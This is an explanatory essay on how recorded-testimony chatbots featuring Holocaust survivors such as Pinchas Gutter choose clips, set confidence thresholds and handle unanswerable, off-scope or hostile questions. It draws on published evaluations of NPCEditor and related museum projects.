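# How a testimony chatbot should handle questions it cannot or should not answer

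## What a testimony chatbot is and why some questions have no answer

A testimony chatbot answers questions by playing recordings that a real witness, usually a Holocaust survivor, made in advance. When someone speaks or types a question, software searches for a recording that answers it and plays it on screen. The software does not compose any answers itself. Museums and schools want such systems because survivors are dying. Artstein and Silver noted in *Ethics for a Combined Human-Machine Dialogue Agent* in 2016 that even the youngest were already in their seventies.

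The witness answered a fixed number of questions, often about a thousand, but visitors can ask anything, so some of their questions will have no answer. The system's builders have to decide how it should respond to these, and the right response depends on why there is no answer.

### One question, from microphone to screen

The best-documented system features Pinchas Gutter, who was born in Łódź in 1932 and survived the Warsaw Ghetto and the Majdanek camp. During testing at the Illinois Holocaust Museum in 2015, someone asked his recording, "Have you ever met Hitler?" *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) includes the exchange.

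The speaker holds down a button and talks into a microphone. In Illinois the speaker is usually a docent, a museum guide who relays or rephrases visitors' questions. Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. On this occasion it incorrectly produced "mermaid Hitler".

That text goes to the matcher, the software that ranks the clips by how well each fits the question. A clip is one recorded statement, stored and played as a unit. *New Dimensions in Testimony Demonstration* (Artstein, Gainer and colleagues, 2016) reports that Gutter's system had over 1,700 clips, almost 18 hours of video. The matcher learns from sample questions that people link by hand to the clips that answer them, and by 2015 the team had collected nearly 7,000 such questions. The matcher uses these links to build a sort of dictionary between the wording of questions and the wording of answers, an idea that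 comes from research on searching documents in one language with a query in another. Given a new question, the matcher uses the dictionary to estimate what a fitting answer would look like, compares that estimate with every clip, and gives each clip a score.

The system then plays the best clip only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, which the software sets during training by weighing bad answers let through against good ones held back. No clip reached it for "mermaid Hitler", so the system needed a fallback, which is whatever it does when it plays no direct answer. Here the fallback was a default clip, a non-answer that Gutter had recorded for such moments, saying "Please repeat that."

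The speaker tried again with "Did you ever meet Hitler?" This time the right clip played, and Gutter explained that a little Jewish boy in Poland had no chance of meeting him. The next question was what Gutter would do if he met Hitler. The system played a Yiddish curse, which Gutter had recorded in reply to a differently worded question about what he would say to Hitler. Visitors don't have to guess the interviewer's exact words, which is the main reason using the system feels like a conversation.

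If the top-ranked clip has played within the last four turns, the system plays a lower-ranked clip that also passes the threshold. If every clip that passes has played recently, the system repeats one, because the designers judged repetition better than a default clip or an irrelevant answer.

### From a menu to an open question

Early systems avoided unanswerable questions by having people choose from preset ones. Around 1990 the Nixon Presidential Library installed a screen on which visitors picked one of over 280 questions and watched a video of Nixon answering it. Some of the footage came from television interviews, and the library had some filmed specially. In the late 1990s Donald Marinelli and Scott Stevens developed the "synthetic interview", in which an actor recorded answers in the role of a historical figure. One later system based on it, "Ben Franklin's Ghost", ran in Philadelphia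 from 2005 to 2007 and had visitors choose their questions from a book.

New Dimensions in Testimony let people ask a real person their own questions in their own words. The University of Southern California (USC) built it through its Institute for Creative Technologies and the USC Shoah Foundation, the testimony archive that Steven Spielberg founded in 1994. *Time-Offset Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor* (Artstein, Traum and colleagues, 2014) presented the proof of concept. It had only 19 statements by Gutter, three of them default clips, and needed a trained demonstrator who knew roughly what to ask.

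The system needed far more material before it could be opened to strangers. Traum and colleagues report that the 1,400 clips from the first full recording session could answer less than 70% of users' questions. A second session to fill the gaps brought the collection to around 2,000 responses, which could answer over 95%. The Illinois museum installed the system in March 2015. Papier (2023), in *An Interactive Biography of the Survivor or a Survivor's Hologram?*, records that the project dropped "New" from its name in 2018. She also points out that the survivors appear in flat video, although newspapers still call them holograms.

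Artstein and Silver point out that the Nixon exhibit could never give the wrong answer, because each question on its menu led to one video. Letting people ask questions in their own words introduced that risk, so a fallback was added to handle it.

### The main systems

Several institutions now offer systems that play recorded answers:

- Dimensions in Testimony is the USC Shoah Foundation's collection, and in 2026 it reached a museum in Panama with Gutter and Lea Zajac de Novera, who testifies in Spanish, as USC Shoah Foundation (2026) announced.
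- USC Interactive Interviews match spoken questions to recorded video with no generative AI, according to USC's *How Interactive Interviews Work*; among the recent additions at the Illinois museum is an interview on the Rwandan genocide, the subject of Axios' *Holocaust museum adding Rwandan genocide to AI interactives* (2025).
- Testimony 360, from Britain's Holocaust Educational Trust and the USC Shoah Foundation, pairs recorded answers with virtual reality headsets for school years 9 to 13, and The JC (2025) names Manfred Goldberg as its first survivor.
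- LediZ, led from LMU Munich, takes spoken or typed questions for Abba Naor, Eva Umlauf and Zilli Schmidt, and its web page suggests questions to ask, as Chemnitz University of Technology's *Giving Holocaust survivors a digital voice in the world* describes.
- The Forever Project, at the National Holocaust Centre and Museum in Laxton, England, has over 1,000 recorded answers from each survivor on average, by a British government notice that Bloom, in *Missed Connection*, quotes.

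AI avatars of witnesses are another matter, and a disputed one: Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, calls them a sacrilege.

### Five reasons for getting no answer

A visitor who hears "please repeat that" can't tell what went wrong. The matcher's score doesn't identify the problem either, since a low score can have several causes and some questions that should get no answer score high. There are five situations to distinguish.

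Sometimes the speech recogniser gets the words wrong, as with "mermaid Hitler". The chatbot is then right to ask the visitor to repeat the question, which worked at once in Illinois. Many recognition errors are harmless. "Vegas can you tell me how old you are" still brought up Gutter's answer about his age. In the proof of concept the recogniser got about one word in five wrong, yet for 91% of utterances the matcher chose the same response as it did from a perfect transcript. Errors that produce a sensible question are more awkward. Google's 2015 recogniser turned "where is Lodz" into "where is lunch", and a clip about food might pass the threshold for that. A recogniser the team trained on the project's own questions got Łódź right, but it transcribed "favorite restaurant" as "favorite rest shot".

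In other cases the text is fine and a fitting clip exists, but the matcher fails to find it. Suppose the question about what Gutter would do if he met Hitler had scored too low to bring up the clip of his curse. Asking the visitor to repeat the question would not help, because a trained matcher gives the same words the same scores. The visitor needs a prompt to rephrase or a similar question to try. Staff can fix this later by linking the question to its clip, as USC Shoah Foundation staff do using the system's logs. This kind of failure is common. Traum and colleagues tested the system on 400 questions that each had a fitting clip. With the threshold set to give fallbacks a fifth of the time, it answered just under two-thirds properly.

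Other questions have no answer because nobody recorded a clip for them. The 19 statements of the proof of concept covered Gutter's childhood, his sister, religion, survival and resistance. They did not cover "How many languages do you speak?", which later became one of the most frequent questions in Illinois. Repeating or rephrasing such a question cannot help, so the system should tell the visitor that it has no answer. In one of his first default clips, Gutter says, "I am afraid I won't be able to answer". *Direct and Mediated Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor* (Lycan and Artstein, 2019) compared Illinois with the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington, where visitors spoke to the same system themselves. The Washington visitors were more personal, asking for jokes and for Gutter's favourite colour, and they more often asked questions that the system had no direct way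 to answer. The docents in Illinois knew the stories and steered towards them.

An off-scope question is one that the institution has decided the witness's recordings should not be used to answer. For example, a visitor might ask Gutter's recording which party to vote for this year. He recorded clips on his outlook on life, and one of them might score well. The threshold would not stop that clip from playing, because it only tests how well a clip fits the question, not whether the chatbot should answer. The chatbot should give a refusal, meaning a deliberate decision not to answer, and the wording should make that decision clear. "Please repeat that" would mislead the visitor and invite a second attempt.

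The last category is hostile and manipulative questions, such as "Why do you lie about the camps?" If the system asks the user to repeat the question, it gives a heckler another turn. A well-matched clip about the camps could be worse, since it makes the survivor appear to be arguing with someone who called him a liar. Artstein and Silver report that users of animated characters are often rude or test the system in bad faith, and that they had seen none of this with Gutter. They add that few people had yet used his system without a moderator or tester in the room, so the finding is weak evidence of how a student alone at a laptop would behave. A blunt question also isn't necessarily hostile. "Why didn't the Jews fight back?" was among the most frequent questions in the Illinois sample, and Gutter had recorded clips on resistance from the beginning, so the system should answer it.

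### Four outcomes

In the ordinary case, the question is legitimate, and four things can happen. The table follows the scheme Lycan and Artstein used to code about 4,000 responses from the two museums.

| Outcome | Does a fitting clip exist? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Right clip | Yes | Plays a clip that addresses the question |
| Wrong clip | Yes or no | Plays a clip that does not address the question |
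| Correct fallback | No | Gives a fallback |
| Missed answer | Yes | Gives a fallback anyway |

Many clips only partly answer a question, so evaluators need a rule for which ones count as right. Lycan and Artstein rated relevance from 1 to 4 and counted 3 and 4 as appropriate. In the version of the scale that Traum and colleagues used, a clip gets a 3 if it answers the question indirectly or also contains irrelevant material. A clip on a related topic that doesn't address the question gets a 2, and so counts as wrong.

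Traum and colleagues also rank a right clip above a fallback, and a fallback above a wrong clip. The table has no row for refusals because it covers only how well a clip fits the question. A clip that perfectly fits an off-scope or hostile question may still be the wrong thing to play.

### Why a wrong clip does more harm here than in a shop

A testimony chatbot shows a real person, with their own face and voice, apparently replying to the question just asked. If the clip is wrong, that person seems to have said something they did not mean. When a shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy, the customer is annoyed, but the words are the shop's own and the shop corrects them.

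Artstein and Silver argue that the witness has a right to fair representation, which means the system should react as the witness would. A default clip that asks the user to repeat the question meets this standard, since anyone might ask that. Many wrong clips do little damage, because they make the survivor look inattentive but he still says what he meant to say. The damage is serious when the new context changes the meaning of his words.

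In their example, a tester asked how Gutter found food in the Warsaw ghetto. In the clip that played, he recalls that food was scarce at first, but that the shops then filled up and a boy who passed as a Christian could buy what he asked for. A historian watching the test noticed that Gutter was describing Warsaw before the ghetto existed. Once the walls were up, he could no longer go to those shops. The clip was true, but it sounded like an answer to the question, so a visitor could have left believing that people in the ghetto bought coffee over the counter. Such a mistake matters for a museum that has to reckon with Holocaust denial, which is why *AI Definitions in Flux* (Aavaranta, Almevik and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Swedish Holocaust Museum, treats keeping visitors' trust as an ethical imperative.

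Nobody knows how often such misrepresentation happens. Artstein and Silver had no measurement, but reasoned that it must be rarer than error in general, since only some errors distort what the speaker meant. That may hold for the speaker's intentions, but it is less certain for misrepresentations of history. Someone rating whether the food clip answers the question could easily accept it, and then it would not be counted as an error.

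They are also fairly forgiving of developers who took proper care, saying that a misleading clip then resembles an honest misunderstanding more than a malicious edit. The comparison is limited because a recording, unlike a survivor in a classroom, can't notice puzzled faces and correct a misunderstanding. Some visitors may not realise that they are watching a recording. In early trials, where hidden human operators chose the clips, a few participants believed they were on a live video call even though the team had told them otherwise. The witness can't always correct a misleading answer later, either. CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026) reports that visitors in Illinois can still question Elster's recording eight years after he died.

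## Recording the fallback clips while the witness can still speak

Aaron Elster has died, so nobody can add to his interview. If the Illinois museum decided that his recording should decline a question, and he was never filmed declining one, the museum could show a text notice, play a default clip that means something else, or synthesise his voice. USC Shoah Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* names two more participants, Stanley Bernath and Eva Kor, who had died when the foundation wrote it.

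Fallback clips in the witness's own voice have to be recorded before the witness dies, so the team needs at least a rough idea of what the chatbot should decline before booking a studio. Staff can change most other parts of the chatbot decades later, for example by adjusting the threshold, linking new questions to old clips or rewording the on-screen text.

Even a living witness is hard to bring back for more recording. In *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?*, Artstein, Leuski and colleagues (2015) say money and logistics limited them to two sessions with Pinchas Gutter, who had to travel from Toronto to a Los Angeles studio staffed by outside specialists. Clips recorded later also look wrong next to the older footage. In *New Dimensions in Testimony*, Traum, Jones and colleagues describe how the crew brought several identical outfits and laid old footage over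 new to match Gutter's posture, but his clothes still hung differently and his mood changed over the days.

### Record, test, record again

The builders needed to know what people would ask before they could record answers, but what people ask depends on how the system responds. So they filmed in two rounds and showed the first to the public before planning the second.

The team began collecting questions in November 2013. Heather Maio drafted a list from twenty years of experience in the field, sent it to historians, trauma specialists, museum educators and others, and consolidated their additions into a "Top 99". More questions came from a commemoration event in New Jersey, where an audience of mostly students aged 12 to 19 watched a film about Gutter's return to Poland and wrote 746 questions for him on 334 cards. The team also wrote prompts for stories it knew he could tell, because a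 good story often answers a question that nobody planned for.

The first filming took five days in March 2014. Gutter is not an actor and could not deliver prepared lines naturally, so he answered an interviewer's questions. Stephen Smith, who directed the USC Shoah Foundation, asked most of them because the two men knew each other well. But Gutter might take for granted things that Smith already knew, so strangers ran some of the sessions. The team also brought in a college student, two high school students and several children aged 8 to 12 to get answers pitched at young people.

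This produced 1,420 clips. The team then ran a Wizard of Oz test, in which hidden people do the job software will do later. The operators sat behind a black screen, or at the back of a classroom, with pages of buttons that started the clips. After several weeks of training, they could reach any clip on those pages in two clicks. On eleven days in June and July 2014, about 120 people talked to Gutter's recordings this way in a museum, a middle school, a university and the team's institute, and they addressed 1,294 remarks to him.

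Afterwards, two of the operators matched every remark to a clip or marked it "can't answer". They put an unanswered question on the list for the second session if more than one person had asked it, and used their judgement for questions that came up once. Four people had asked "Where do you live now?" in those words, and no clip answered it directly, although Gutter had mentioned his home in passing. Several others assumed he had settled in the United States, so the team planned a clip to correct them. Many wanted to hear about his work, his children and his present life.

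The team left some gaps on purpose. Gutter tells how camp guards made prisoners carry heavy stones, and one participant asked why. In an earlier draft of their paper, Artstein and colleagues argue that nobody can record every follow-up to every story, and that a default clip such as "I have nothing to say about that topic" should handle the rest. They are right about the follow-ups, but with that clip, a visitor who asks an earnest question about forced labour would hear a survivor brush it off.

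The second session, in August 2014, lasted two days and added 597 clips. The team brought back one of the child interviewers to ask naive questions, the kind that show little grasp of Gutter's circumstances, so that Gutter would answer them sincerely.

### How much the recordings covered

After the first session, Gutter's clips directly answered at least 58% of what the 120 people said. A technical error left another 11% of the remarks unlabelled. Excluding those raises the share to about two-thirds, which fits the figure of under 70% that Traum and colleagues gave later. The clips answered 74% of the experts' list but only 49% of the New Jersey cards, even though the team had used the cards to write its script.

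Expert guesses were useful but too narrow. In the first six days of testing, 29% of remarks were versions of questions on the Top 99 list, 42% were other questions, and 29% were not questions. People said thank you and goodbye, or remarked that music is important in life, and a team that scripts only answers will have no clip to play in response.

The team measured coverage after the second session on three test days with the automated system, in December 2014 and January 2015. Annotators looked for the best clip for each of 1,667 remarks and found no direct answer for 55 of them, about 3%. The worst day's figure was 5%, which is the basis for the published figure of 95% coverage. Clips from the second session were the best choice for between 29% and 37% of remarks, depending on the day. In an earlier draft, the team had expected 20% to 30% of remarks to stay unanswered even after the second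 session, so the two extra days of filming improved coverage far more than expected.

These numbers are the share of questions that a person choosing from all the clips could have answered, and the matcher answers fewer. They also come from one witness and two local venues. Even at 95%, a class that asks twenty questions should expect one that no clip answers.

A new project may not need 2,000 clips. That total includes duplicates and retakes, which probably explains why the working system had about 1,700. Annotators needed only 701 different statements as best answers to 4,081 remarks made to the automated system, close to the 600 to 700 predicted to be enough in the earlier draft. However, nobody knows beforehand which 700 statements will be needed.

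### Predicting the questions instead

The National Holocaust Centre and Museum in England, home of the Forever Project, did more of the work before filming. *Question-Answering Virtual Humans based on Pre-recorded Testimonies for Holocaust Education*, by Ma, Coward and Walker, describes the museum's Interact project, which had processed ten survivors' testimonies when the paper was written.

Staff first record the survivor's talk as a guide, transcribe it and mark every person, place, object, date and digression. They plot these on a "lifeline chart", with age on one axis and displacement on the other. The line starts with the survivor's birth in their home town and follows them as they grow older and are driven from place to place. A group of 8 to 10 people then spends a day working along the line, writing down questions an audience might ask at each point. The survivor answers a selection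 of these, and the group writes a second round of questions based on the answers.

The same group writes subjective questions about feelings, faith and opinions, using a map of topics based on what schoolchildren had asked at the museum. Many of these questions would suit any survivor. The team then approves and ranks all the questions. For each survivor, there are about 500 specific to the testimony and 550 subjective ones. Filming takes five days.

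The project team also has to decide when two differently worded questions count as one. "Have you ever experienced survivor guilt?" counts as the same question as a longer version about surviving when so many others perished. But "Have you forgiven the perpetrators?" stays separate from "Have you forgiven those involved?", because the second could include people who stood by, and a survivor may feel differently about them.

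Ma and colleagues also relate the length of the opening testimony, T, to the total length of the answers about its facts, N. Their formula is N = (1/T) × D, where D is a "discovery factor". They give no value for D, so the formula is only a rule of thumb. They reason that a short talk leaves out details, so the audience has to use its questions to learn the basic story. Their survivors talk for 40 minutes to an hour before taking questions. If students open a chatbot without hearing the story first, they will probably ask more factual questions, and more of those questions will have no recorded answer.

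Interact's method has no public test between writing the questions and filming the answers. Ma and colleagues report only a small accuracy test, with no coverage figure to compare with Gutter's 95%. The Gutter project gives some reason for caution, since 120 people brought up things within weeks that its experts and its 746 written questions had not covered. Interact's method is cheaper, because its second round of questions comes before the expensive filming. A museum that can afford only one studio week could combine the two methods by filming rough answers on an ordinary camera, running a Wizard of Oz test with those, and then booking the studio. Neither project did this, but nothing in the procedure requires cinema-quality footage for the test, and the Gutter team itself tested with rough cuts.

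Interact's matcher sometimes found answers to questions nobody had asked, such as a survivor's favourite food, in a reply to a different question. Teams cannot count on finding enough non-answers that way.

### Which non-answers to record

Gutter sometimes asked for a repeat or said "I don't know" during his interviews, but not often enough or in enough different ways. The interviewers therefore asked him to repeat certain statements, or asked him questions after telling him not to answer them directly. The earlier draft calls these clips "particularly difficult to elicit". Survivors come to the studio to answer questions. Abba Naor, whom the Munich project LediZ filmed over five days, said afterwards that he had tried to answer almost every question because that was why he had come.

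The table lists the non-answers a witness should record. "Recommended" in the last column means that none of these projects reports recording such a clip as a fallback, and that the wording is only a suggestion.

| Type of clip | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat | "Could you please repeat that?" | Documented by Artstein and colleagues |
| Not knowing | "I don't know." | Documented by Artstein and colleagues |
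| Being unable to answer | "I have nothing to say about that topic." | Documented by Artstein and colleagues |
| Correction of a false assumption | "I never moved to the United States. I live in Toronto." | Type documented by Artstein and colleagues, wording invented |
| Bridge to another topic or a story | "Let me tell you about my grandfather's horses." | Type documented by Traum and colleagues, wording invented |
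| Declining a subject | "I would rather not speak about that." | Recommended |
| Reply to denial | "I was there, and I have told you what I saw." | Recommended |
| Reply to an insult | "Let us speak politely to each other." | Recommended |
| Statement that this is a recording | "I recorded these answers in 2014, so I cannot hear you." | Recommended |

If the witness records "I don't know" as a fallback and the matcher misses a clip that answers the question, he may seem not to know his own sister's name. "I can't answer that here" avoids this problem and works just as well when no such clip exists.

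LediZ came close to covering denial when it ranked "What would you say to a Holocaust denier?" fifth among its questions for Naor. But an answer to that question is about deniers, and a visitor who has just called the camps a lie needs an answer addressed to them. A team should record both. The interviewer can describe the situation ("some people will say this to your recording") without acting it out, and the witness may prefer not to record a reply.

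The witness should record mild replies to insults, because the software will sometimes play them at the wrong moment. For example, a child who bluntly asks why the Jews didn't fight back could trigger one. "Let us speak politely to each other" would be an odd reply, but an angry rebuke would hurt the child and misrepresent the witness, since few survivors would scold a child for that question.

When the witness says in the clip that this is a recording, visitors learn why their question can't be answered. As Ballis, Gloe and colleagues point out in *Interaktive 3D-Zeugnisse von Holocaust-Überlebenden* (2021), a survivor in the room who can't answer can at least explain why, suggest something else or look it up for next time. A recording can only offer an explanation that someone filmed. The clip should also mention the year, because answers about the witness's present life go out of date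 and visitors will ask about events after the filming. When asked about the stones, Gutter's recording replied, "I have nothing to say about that topic." A clip in which he said that this is a recording and that nobody asked him about it at the time would have been a better answer.

Witnesses can talk about the system itself without spoiling the conversation. *Vibrant Memory Production* (Barth, 2024) quotes a clip in which Eva Umlauf, the other survivor LediZ filmed at that time, says she has doubts about the project. She wonders whether it will affect children in the same way as a living person answering in front of them.

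These sessions suggest a few practices, although no project has tested them. A default clip can follow any other clip, so it needs a neutral expression. A cheerful "Could you repeat that?" would jar after an account of a murdered family. Recording several takes on different days gives the system a better chance of matching the previous clip. The witness should also record the non-answers early in the week, since Naor had a heavy cold by the end of his. They are short, so recording three versions of each would take less time than recording one long story.

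### What the witness agrees to

Artstein and Silver call consent a fundamental right of the speaker and think Gutter obviously gave his. They find Nixon's case harder. He attended the dedication of his library, so he presumably agreed to its menu of questions. Artstein and Silver leave open whether anyone could assume his consent if the library had later let visitors ask anything and had software choose the clips. Nixon had also recorded many hours of interviews for future generations, but that does not mean he would have wanted snippets played as replies to a stranger.

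The witness gives up control over which question each clip will answer. Artstein and Silver argue that a clip can still count as the witness's own act if the witness meant to communicate with future users and has some knowledge of the system's output or control over it. Since nobody can direct the system once it is running, the second condition depends on the software pairing questions with clips as the witness would, so that the witness could have predicted the result.

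To get informed consent, the team should show the witness real exchanges, including bad ones such as Gutter's clip about buying food in Warsaw. A witness who has only heard a description of the system working well cannot predict what it will do. The team should also explain that staff will keep linking new questions to the clips after the witness's death. A Wizard of Oz test is a good time to do both, since it produces real exchanges while there is still a session left to make changes.

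USC Shoah Foundation says that survivors may bring family, take breaks, stop the recording or make other requests, and that a staff member looks after their well-being. It also says that it does not alter their answers and that formal agreements oblige exhibiting institutions to present the interviews as intended. These protections do not give survivors a way to close a subject.

LediZ's recordings show why a witness needs a fallback clip. The team included a few questions based on false assumptions because visitors would ask them. One was how Umlauf had felt at the liberation, when she was two years old. She refused to answer and asked the team to strike the question. Naor would not discuss his work for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, but his other answers contain hints about it. A visitor who asks about Mossad could easily get one of those answers, because the matcher has no record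 of his refusal.

A witness's refusal to answer a question in the studio does not by itself close the subject in the finished chatbot. The team has to write the refusal down, film a version of it that can be played to visitors, and keep both with the clips. LediZ did not show the survivors its questions in advance, to keep their answers spontaneous. A team can preserve that spontaneity and still go through a list of subjects with the witness beforehand, asking which are closed to everyone and which only to children. Some questions will concern things nobody could have listed, such as a war that starts twenty years later. For those, the witness can state a general rule, for example that no clip may be used as an opinion on current politics, and name a relative or colleague to decide cases the rule does not cover.

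## Deciding when no recording fits the question

Once the witness has recorded answers and non-answers, software has to choose between them for each question. Raising the threshold for playing an answer makes wrong clips rarer but missed answers more common, so a team has to decide how many missed answers it will accept to prevent one wrong clip.

### How NPCEditor chooses a clip

Gutter's system and the Interact project both used NPCEditor, a program that USC's Institute for Creative Technologies first developed in 2004 and 2005 for animated characters. Leuski and Traum (2011) describe the method in *NPCEditor*.

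NPCEditor predicts the words of a fitting answer to a new question and compares the clips with that prediction. It does this because a simple matcher, which would play the clip linked to the most similar sample question, would ignore what the witness says in the clip.

The chatbot has to predict whether a recording answers a question, because the question and its answer may have no words in common. *Building Effective Question Answering Characters* (Leuski, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which someone asks "what happened here?" and a witness replies that somebody released the animals that morning.

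The prediction is a weighted average over all the linked pairs. For a new question Q with the words q1 to qm, the probability of finding the word a in a fitting answer is:

P(a | Q) = Σ [ P(a | answer s) × P(q1 | question s) × … × P(qm | question s) ] ÷ Σ [ P(q1 | question s) × … × P(qm | question s) ]

Both sums run over every linked pair s. The product of the q terms is large when the sample question uses mostly the same words as the new one, so pairs with similar questions get the most weight in the average.

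Suppose someone asks "Did you have a sister?" and only three linked pairs have nonzero weights, of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "twin" makes up 5% of the words in the first answer, 2% in the second and none in the third, its predicted share is 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 2%, or 3.6%. NPCEditor makes this calculation for every word in the answers.

A word that never appears in a sample question would have a probability of zero, which would make the whole product of word probabilities zero. The program avoids this by mixing in the word's frequency across all the sample questions, so one misheard word doesn't necessarily prevent a match.

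The program then measures how far each clip's words are from the prediction, using a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(a | Q) × log [ P(a | Q) ÷ P(a | clip) ]

D is zero if the clip's word frequencies equal the predicted ones, and it grows as they differ more. NPCEditor uses −D as the clip's score, so the closest match scores highest. The score ranks the clips, but it is not a probability and does not measure how likely a clip is to be right.

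NPCEditor sets the threshold by testing values on a random part of the training questions. For Gutter's system, the team set it to maximise the F-score, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of available right answers that the program returns. The F-score is a reasonable default for a search engine, but it doesn't measure how much a wrong clip hurts a survivor or misleads a child.

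Leuski and colleagues compared NPCEditor's method with two others on SGT Blackwell, an animated soldier with 1,261 sample questions and 60 kinds of response. NPCEditor's method chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 58% for matching new questions to old ones and 53% for a support vector machine, then one of the best text classifiers. On seven smaller characters, the averages were 53%, 49% and 48%. The support vector machine was slightly more accurate on the smallest, which had only eight answers, so NPCEditor's method seems to suit larger collections.

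That experiment included questions outside the soldier's subject, for which a non-answer counted as correct. But the accuracy figure combines these with the on-topic questions, so it doesn't show how often the program recognised that it had no answer.

### The 2015 test of Gutter's system

Traum and colleagues' 2015 figures are still the most useful ones for a testimony chatbot. Their 400 test questions came from the last day of testing in 2014, when most questioners were from outside the project.

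To mark the results, the team needed to know every clip that fitted each question. Checking 400 questions against 1,726 clips would have required about 690,000 judgements, too many to make by hand. The team therefore ran the questions through several versions of the matcher and rated only the clips that scored above the threshold in at least one version. They rated 3,737 pairs of question and clip, of which 1,838 fitted.

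So about half of the clips that passed at least one threshold did not fit. Some of those came from weaker versions of the matcher, and many ranked below the top clip. Still, the rule that plays a lower-ranked clip when the best one has just played risks choosing a clip that passes the threshold but does not fit.

The table gives results per 100 spoken questions, which Google's recogniser had turned into text. The right-hand column is approximate because the team reported ranges.

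| Outcome | Threshold giving 20% fallbacks | Threshold giving 30% fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Right clip | 64 | just under 60 |
| Wrong clip | 16 | 10–11 |
| Missed answer | 20 | 30 |

Every fallback in the bottom row is a missed answer because the team had kept only questions with a fitting clip. The test therefore measured how often the system found an answer that was there. A builder can't use it to predict how many questions without a recorded answer would bring up a wrong clip.

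Speech recognition caused only a small part of the errors. With perfect transcripts and a fallback reply to 20% of questions, the chatbot still played a wrong clip for 14% of questions, compared with 16% using Google's recogniser.

Training on the full set of nearly 7,000 questions cut errors by about a third compared with using only the interviewers' own questions from the studio. The team saw no sign that the benefit of adding more was levelling off, and hoped to reach 17,000 questions, or ten per clip.

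However, the extra questions need to be about the same subject. *Error Return Plots* (Artstein, 2011) compares versions of Ada and Grace, two animated guides at Boston's Museum of Science, before and after researchers added material on unrelated topics. The original matcher made errors on 10% of questions when it had to answer all of them, and almost none when it could give fallbacks to a fifth of them. The enlarged versions made more errors on the original questions, and allowing more fallbacks did not easily remove those errors. A museum that adds a large new subject to a witness's collection should therefore retest the old questions.

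### What a stricter threshold gains and costs

Artstein's paper also shows how to plot the whole trade-off between wrong clips and fallbacks. The team makes the matcher answer every test question, then sorts the answers by score. It replaces the answers with fallbacks one at a time, starting with the lowest score, and counts the wrong clips that remain after each replacement. The plotted count falls steeply where fallbacks replace wrong clips and stays flat where they replace right ones.

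In Gutter's system, raising the fallback rate from 20% to 30% removed about five wrong clips per 100 questions, but also about five right ones. The score still picked out wrong clips better than chance. At the 20% rate, 16 of the 80 clips that played were wrong, so removing ten at random would have taken out only about two wrong ones.

The stricter threshold is better only if a wrong clip does more harm than a right clip does good. If a fallback counts as zero, a right clip as a benefit b and a wrong clip as a harm h, the stricter threshold prevents 5h of harm but loses 5b of benefit.

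The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. If the best clip has a probability p of being right, playing it is worthwhile on average when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h. Rearranged, that is:

p > h ÷ (b + h)

If a wrong clip does as much harm as a right clip does good, the chatbot should play any clip that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong clip does four times as much harm, the chatbot should play only clips with a better than 80% chance of being right. In that case, Gutter's threshold should probably have been stricter still, because the clips between the two settings were right only about half the time.

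A museum that follows this rule may not like the result, because even at 30%, nearly one in three answerable questions gets a fallback such as "please repeat that." If fallbacks occurred independently, a visitor's next two questions would both get one 4% of the time at the lower setting and 9% at the higher. In practice they probably cluster, since a visitor who asks about a subject the matcher handles badly will often ask about it again.

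Artstein considers a fallback about once in five questions "usually acceptable" in short question-and-answer conversations, but he was writing about animated characters and presents this as a working figure. Traum and colleagues also relied on informal impressions to judge that Gutter's numbers allowed a reasonable conversation. Neither judgment is strong evidence that a 20% fallback rate is right for a school class talking to a survivor.

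A missed answer may delay a visitor by only a few seconds, as it did for the visitor who repeated the question about Hitler. A stricter threshold then does less harm than the table suggests, provided the fallback leads to a successful second try.

Unanswerable questions also favour a stricter threshold, because it produces more fallbacks, and a fallback is always better than a clip when no clip fits. Only about 3% of remarks in the later tests of Gutter's system had no direct answer, but many more will have none in a small new collection.

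The threshold also doesn't filter out misleading clips that score well. The clip about buying food in Warsaw seemed to answer the question, so a stricter threshold might have removed dozens of harmless near-misses without removing that clip. Staff have to find such clips by reading or watching the exchanges.

### Who should choose the setting

NPCEditor can calculate a threshold automatically, so a project can easily leave the decision to the software's default. For Interact, however, Ma and colleagues describe a "customer defined threshold", so the institution running the exhibit could set its own.

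That is the better arrangement, since the choice depends on values that programmers have no special knowledge of. Artstein notes that a system meant to give accurate information may need to limit misunderstandings, while one built around a story may need to limit requests for clarification. A testimony chatbot is both kinds of system, so historians will worry about false impressions and educators about a class that loses interest after three fallbacks.

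Artstein and Silver set no limit on how much misrepresentation is acceptable, because they expect it to vary by application. Witnesses should have a say while they are alive, since a wrong clip will show them giving an answer that doesn't fit the question. Some may not want the chatbot to be cautious. Abba Naor, who had come to the studio to answer questions, might prefer an occasional odd reply to repeated refusals to answer.

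Few people can say in the abstract whether it takes two right clips or five to make up for a wrong one, but they can judge examples. The developers could show the witness, an educator and a historian the twenty or thirty exchanges that would change if the threshold moved, and ask which version of each they prefer. No testimony project described here reports doing this, but a team that already has test questions could do it in an afternoon.

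A single threshold may also be too crude. Wrongly playing a clip about Gutter's favourite song does little damage, but playing one about his sister's death in reply to a casual question about families could upset a child and make Gutter seem strange. The rule above implies a higher threshold for clips that would do more harm if misplaced. Staff could mark these clips when they link the questions.

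### Interact's 42 questions

Ma and colleagues tested their matcher on 42 questions and sorted the results by whether a fitting answer existed. Their sample is a tenth the size of the one used to test Gutter's system, but it includes a few unanswerable questions.

| What the system did | Fitting clip existed (38 questions) | No fitting clip (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Played a relevant answer | 31 | – |
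| Played an irrelevant answer | 5 | 2 |
| Gave no answer | 2 | 2 |

The system returned 38 answers, of which 31 were relevant, a precision of 81.6%. Its recall, the share of answerable questions that got a relevant answer, was coincidentally also 31 out of 38.

These percentages look more exact than they are. With 31 successes in 38 tries, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 67% to 91%. One more mistake would have lowered the precision by nearly three percentage points.

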